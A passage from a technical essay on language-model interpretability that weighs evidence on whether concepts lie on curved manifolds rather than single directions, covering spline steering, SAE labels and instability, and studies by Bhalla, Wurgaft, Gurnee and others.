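The tails of the predictions may explain the failure. With a mean of 300, a normal distribution puts the logit for 700 at 8 below the peak. Suppose the model's logits instead never fall more than 4 below the peak. At the halfway point, the logit for 300 is the average of 0 and −4, which is −2. The logit for 500 is also −2, so both numbers are equally likely and the predictions spread out. Comparing the model's logits for distant numbers with those of a normal distribution would test this explanation.

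When the input itself changes, the model doesn't follow the curve either. In another experiment, the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 after the first thousand. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread increased and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value. A wider spread is sensible when the next number could come from either distribution. This behavior resembles the straight path more than the spline, so a path that keeps the spread constant may not be the one the model would take by itself.

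### When a straight vector does as well

The two kinds of steering differ only between the endpoints. To make a model answer "Friday" instead of "Monday", one can move the activation directly to the average activation for Friday, and the shape of the path doesn't matter.

The difference is also small for short moves. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring weekdays is 0.10 inside the circle. For days three apart, it is 0.78 inside, most of the way to the centre.

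If a concept lies along a single direction, there is no curve to follow. Wurgaft and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering such a concept increased its log-probability linearly. Similarly, changing the strength of GraphCast's storm feature was enough to make a predicted hurricane stronger or weaker. Following a curve does not guarantee control, since the robot turned its wrist the opposite way when steered along one.

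It is unclear which kind of steering suits many of the behaviours people most want to control, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. To fit a spline, Wurgaft and colleagues had to know in advance how the values were related. Knowing this is easy for ages and months, but for flattery, researchers would first have to find a scale on which to order the examples.

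## Should curves replace directions as the unit of interpretation?

Bhalla and colleagues draw a larger lesson from their work on SAEs. They want interpretability research to take geometric objects, such as curves, as its basic units. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post that Atticus Geiger and six colleagues published in May 2026, makes much the same case for a wider audience. The argument runs roughly as follows:

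1. Many of the variables that networks represent lie on curved manifolds.
2. Networks compute with those manifolds.
3. Tools built on single directions, such as SAEs, misdescribe them.
4. Interpretability should therefore use geometric objects as its units.

Geiger and colleagues compare these shapes to data structures. Someone who didn't know what bits are could learn something about how a laptop sorts a list of numbers, but would never fully understand it. They think the same is true of anyone who studies a network's computations without knowing the shapes those computations act on.

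In their abstract, Bhalla and colleagues ask for methods that treat geometric objects, "not just individual directions", as basic units. Their closing section goes further and proposes recovering geometric structures "rather than individual directions". The proposal in the abstract is hard to dispute, since a character count that takes up six dimensions is not a single direction. The stronger proposal, to replace directions, needs more support.

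### How common curves are

Bhalla and colleagues claim that manifolds are ubiquitous in language models. Their own evidence comes from nine variables in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B: colour, temperature, age, geographical position, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. They chose subjects in which a concept can vary continuously, so the nine cases show that such concepts can have an orderly geometry, but not what share of the model's concepts have one.

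It isn't clear how many of the nine are curved. The paper lists the geometry of four of them (temperature, age, formality and sentence length) as "line". "Line" probably refers to the order of the values and not to straightness, because the paper also cites Haiku's twisting character count as an example of a "linear topology". The PCA plots can't show which of the nine are curved, since PCA bends almost any smooth sweep into an arch.

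The dozens of papers Goodfire cites show that curves turn up in many kinds of network, and Goodfire calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable." But a researcher who looks for a ring of months and finds one doesn't learn how the network represents concepts that nobody has plotted.

A search that doesn't start from a chosen variable is more informative. Engels and colleagues ran one and found only three clear cases (days, months and years), but they may have missed others, so three is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

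Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, come closest to a survey. They conclude that multi-dimensional geometries are "highly prevalent" in language models. Each feature of their autoencoder computes a weighted sum of squared readings of the activation:

$$z_i = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2$$

Each feature reads as many dimensions as it has nonzero weights $\lambda_j$. Letting features read several dimensions lowered the reconstruction error, which suggests that many concepts take up more than one dimension.

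However, a feature can span several dimensions without being a curve. The sum $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which can detect a circle of radius 1, also equals 1 at four separate clusters at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Dooms and colleagues open their paper with three hand-picked features from Qwen 3.5 and describe none of them as a smooth curve. One responds to years, which lie in overlapping flat subspaces. Another responds to words connected with the United States, which form clusters by meaning, and the third separates "for example" from other uses of "for".

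Bassi and Tomar's cleanest case is bracket depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. In the middle and late layers, one principal component explains more than 90% of the variance among the average activations for each depth. They present this as a replication of the curved manifold in Haiku, but Haiku's curve takes six components to reach 95%, so the curve for bracket depth would be nearly straight. The activations may not form a scale. In the layer of Gemma-2-2B that they plot, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction and depth 0 stands apart, much as they would if the model had only a yes-or-no feature for being inside any brackets.

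They also used a linear probe to predict the order of magnitude of numbers in text, with a test R² between 0.54 and 0.69, depending on the model. Yet the averages followed no clear order, and none of the top SAE features in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily as the order of magnitude increased. A probe can therefore predict an ordered variable even when its values don't lie in order along a curve.

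None of these studies measures how common curves are. A proper measurement would draw groups of features at random and sort them into single directions, separate clusters, flat regions and curves. It would also compare each apparent curve with random data of equal smoothness.

The claim that networks compute with curves is well supported for the character count, but less so elsewhere. Llama, for example, stores the months in a ring but adds them in base 10.

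Much of the evidence also comes from one company, Goodfire, which gathers its posts on the subject in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026). Thirteen of the fourteen people who wrote Bhalla and colleagues' paper also worked on the steering study by Wurgaft and colleagues, and six of the seven who wrote Goodfire's May post are among those thirteen. Agreement between these works is therefore weak confirmation. The group has published inconvenient results too. Sheridan Feucht, one of the thirteen, is first author of the study that found the base-10 addition. Engels and colleagues, mostly at MIT, and Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic provide evidence from outside the company, though their two papers share an author, Wes Gurnee.

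### Which linear hypothesis curves refute

Goodfire's post says in a note that "linear" is ambiguous and that some definitions allow curves. The post uses the word to mean that each concept is a direction and that distance along it gives the concept's intensity. The way Haiku represents character count is good evidence that this view doesn't hold for every variable. Haiku doesn't represent the count as the length of a vector along one direction, and neighbouring counts have related directions.

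Olah's version, in Anthropic's 2024 update, still holds because it requires only addition and scaling. A curve can meet both conditions if each of its points defines a ray from the origin, as on the cone described earlier.

A network can then add an angle of 40° to "legal text" as it would add "French", and a researcher who cares only about the value 40° can treat its ray as an ordinary direction. Olah therefore expects most interpretability work to need little change to handle such features. If features did not add or scale, researchers would have to revisit basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

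Engels and colleagues hold much the same view. They call their circles linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, but also non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

Even the circle is a sum of directions, since each of its points equals cos $t$ times one direction plus sin $t$ times another. But the two directions don't each have a meaning of their own. When the circle represents the days of the week, for example, neither cos $t$ nor sin $t$ corresponds to a concept that a text would be about.

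Other findings would be stronger evidence against Olah's version. One would be a network in which length represents something other than strength. Csordás and colleagues reported roughly this in recurrent networks in 2024, in what they called "onion-like" representations. Another would be a curve that rotates or changes shape with the context, like the imaginary English and French circles, because a value's contribution would then depend on the other features present. Tiblias and colleagues reported that the representation of dates changes shape with the question, which could be an example, but their clusters may only reflect the season word the model had just read.

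The best-studied curves support addition. Haiku represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and it can use the sum of the two representations to decide whether to break the line.

Olah also asked when a set of points should count as one multi-dimensional feature rather than several one-dimensional features that occur together. He suggested looking for continuity, for instance by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues have since run almost exactly this test on Llama and found no continuity. By Olah's criterion, the days of the week, the most famous example of a curve, are weak evidence for treating curves as units of interpretation.

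### Two descriptions of one mechanism

The blog post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes the more ambitious claim that researchers can usefully decompose any mechanism in a network into directions that each have a specific function. In the comments, its author says that a mechanism that is hard to express this way would count against the claim. Line breaking in Haiku is a good test because Gurnee and colleagues described it in terms of both directions and curves.

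Let the features for the character count have strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, and let those for the line width have strengths $g_j$ and directions $e_j$. An attention head compares the two activations through a fixed matrix $A$, so its score is

$$\sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\,\big(d_i^{\top}A\,e_j\big)$$

With ten features on each side, this takes a table of 100 numbers. On the plain circle, the score is $\cos(a + d - b)$, which takes only one number, the rotation $d$. The table is correct except for the error in rebuilding the activations from features, but a reader could study it for a long time without noticing that the head performs a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

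So features can express the mechanism, at a price. Whether that refutes the strong claim depends on how much weight "usefully" has to carry.

The geometric description also has a drawback. Gurnee and colleagues found it only after using features to learn what to look for. In their failed first attempt with probes and patching, they didn't know which variables to separate, didn't expect to find the width only on the newline, and used probes for a single direction. A method that requires someone to name the variable first would have helped them little.

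"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes the geometric approach as straightforward for known continuous variables, but says it takes researchers a lot of time and is hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise. The paper uses geometry for the character counts and features alone for the parts that deal with meaning, such as predicting that the next word is "aluminum". It is hard to see what curve would have worked better there.

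Bhalla and colleagues' discovery method starts from SAE features, and the block-sparse featurizer finds flat subspaces in which someone still has to look for a curve. Better tools may find the curves without help. Goodfire says that methods based on directions remain useful to researchers who keep their limits in mind. At present, directions are the better place to start, and a curve is the better final description when one exists and the variable is known. This does not prove that curves should replace directions as the unit of interpretation.

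### Labels, retraining and steering

Bhalla and colleagues think that curves explain three common complaints about SAEs: misleading labels, dictionaries that change between training runs, and unreliable steering. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

The case for using curves is strongest for labeling features, as the cold-weather and extreme-heat features on Llama's temperature curve showed. This matters to anyone who monitors a model through single features, because when the extreme-heat feature is inactive on a mild day, the model may still represent the temperature elsewhere on the curve.

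Goodfire's May post gives a stranger example, a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Words like "door" are at one end, "car" is further along, and "wire" is at the other end. The post lists 23 SAE features that rebuild the curve, with automatically generated labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and one about the sides of triangles. The labels are more informative than the post suggests, because 17 of the 23 concern words or fragments that contain "or". A careful reader of the whole list could guess that spelling or sound was involved, but probably not that the words form a scale. The post doesn't test whether the model uses this curve to rhyme.

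Gurnee and colleagues similarly found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and could not tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear when they measured the features on synthetic text with known line widths. Plotting a feature against a suspected variable is therefore a sensible way to check the feature's label, though nobody has measured how often this would change the label.

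Instability is a problem for SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is that several tilings, or several sets of axes, can fit one curve equally well. But different tilings may not differ enough to explain the result. If two SAEs each cover a circle with ten evenly spaced directions, every direction in one is within 18° of a direction in the other, however the two sets are rotated. That is a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In Miao and colleagues' study of 3D objects, the average similarity between matched directions was less than half that, so shifted tiles on simple curves can't be the full explanation there.

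Different sets of axes for the same flat space can differ more. Four perpendicular directions can be replaced by four others that each have a similarity of only 0.5 with every original. But this can happen only if an SAE captures a manifold with a few shared directions, which Bhalla and colleagues did not find in Llama.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar tiles in dictionaries of different sizes, which is also evidence against the idea that many tilings are equally good. They suspect that the start of the line fixes where the tiles fall. If so, repeated training should produce the same tiles for an open scale with a natural zero, but shifted tiles for a closed loop such as hue, which has no start.

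The evidence for the explanation is indirect. SAEs agree on positions along a manifold, and Dooms and colleagues found that autoencoders with different built-in assumptions recover the same subspace from different dictionary entries. Both results compare different designs, not repeated runs of one design, and any autoencoders that reconstruct accurately will agree to some extent.

If a feature lies on a circle, steering it by adding a direction should mostly make the feature stronger and never quite reach the intended value. For example, if an activation is at 0° on a circle of radius 1, adding the direction of the tile at 36° moves it to 18° and makes it 1.9 units long. Adding three times as much moves it to 27°, with a length of 3.9. Subtracting the old tile's direction while adding the new one would land exactly on 36°.

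Wurgaft and colleagues tested part of this idea and found that straight paths between distant values gave worse outputs than curved ones. But they steered between average activations, not with SAE features. Bhalla and colleagues steered through a series of averages, and the model's description of the temperature changed smoothly from words like "freezing" to words like "burning". Their experiment also lacked a comparison with an SAE feature, and it didn't test a single fixed vector.

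Curvature remains a proposed explanation for why single SAE features steer poorly. A direct test would take a temperature feature that steers badly and compare three edits: adding the feature, replacing the feature active at the current temperature with it, and adding the average difference between hot and mild prompts. Adding the average difference also moves the activation in a straight line, so if it worked well at every starting temperature, the feature, not the curve, would be the cause of the poor steering.
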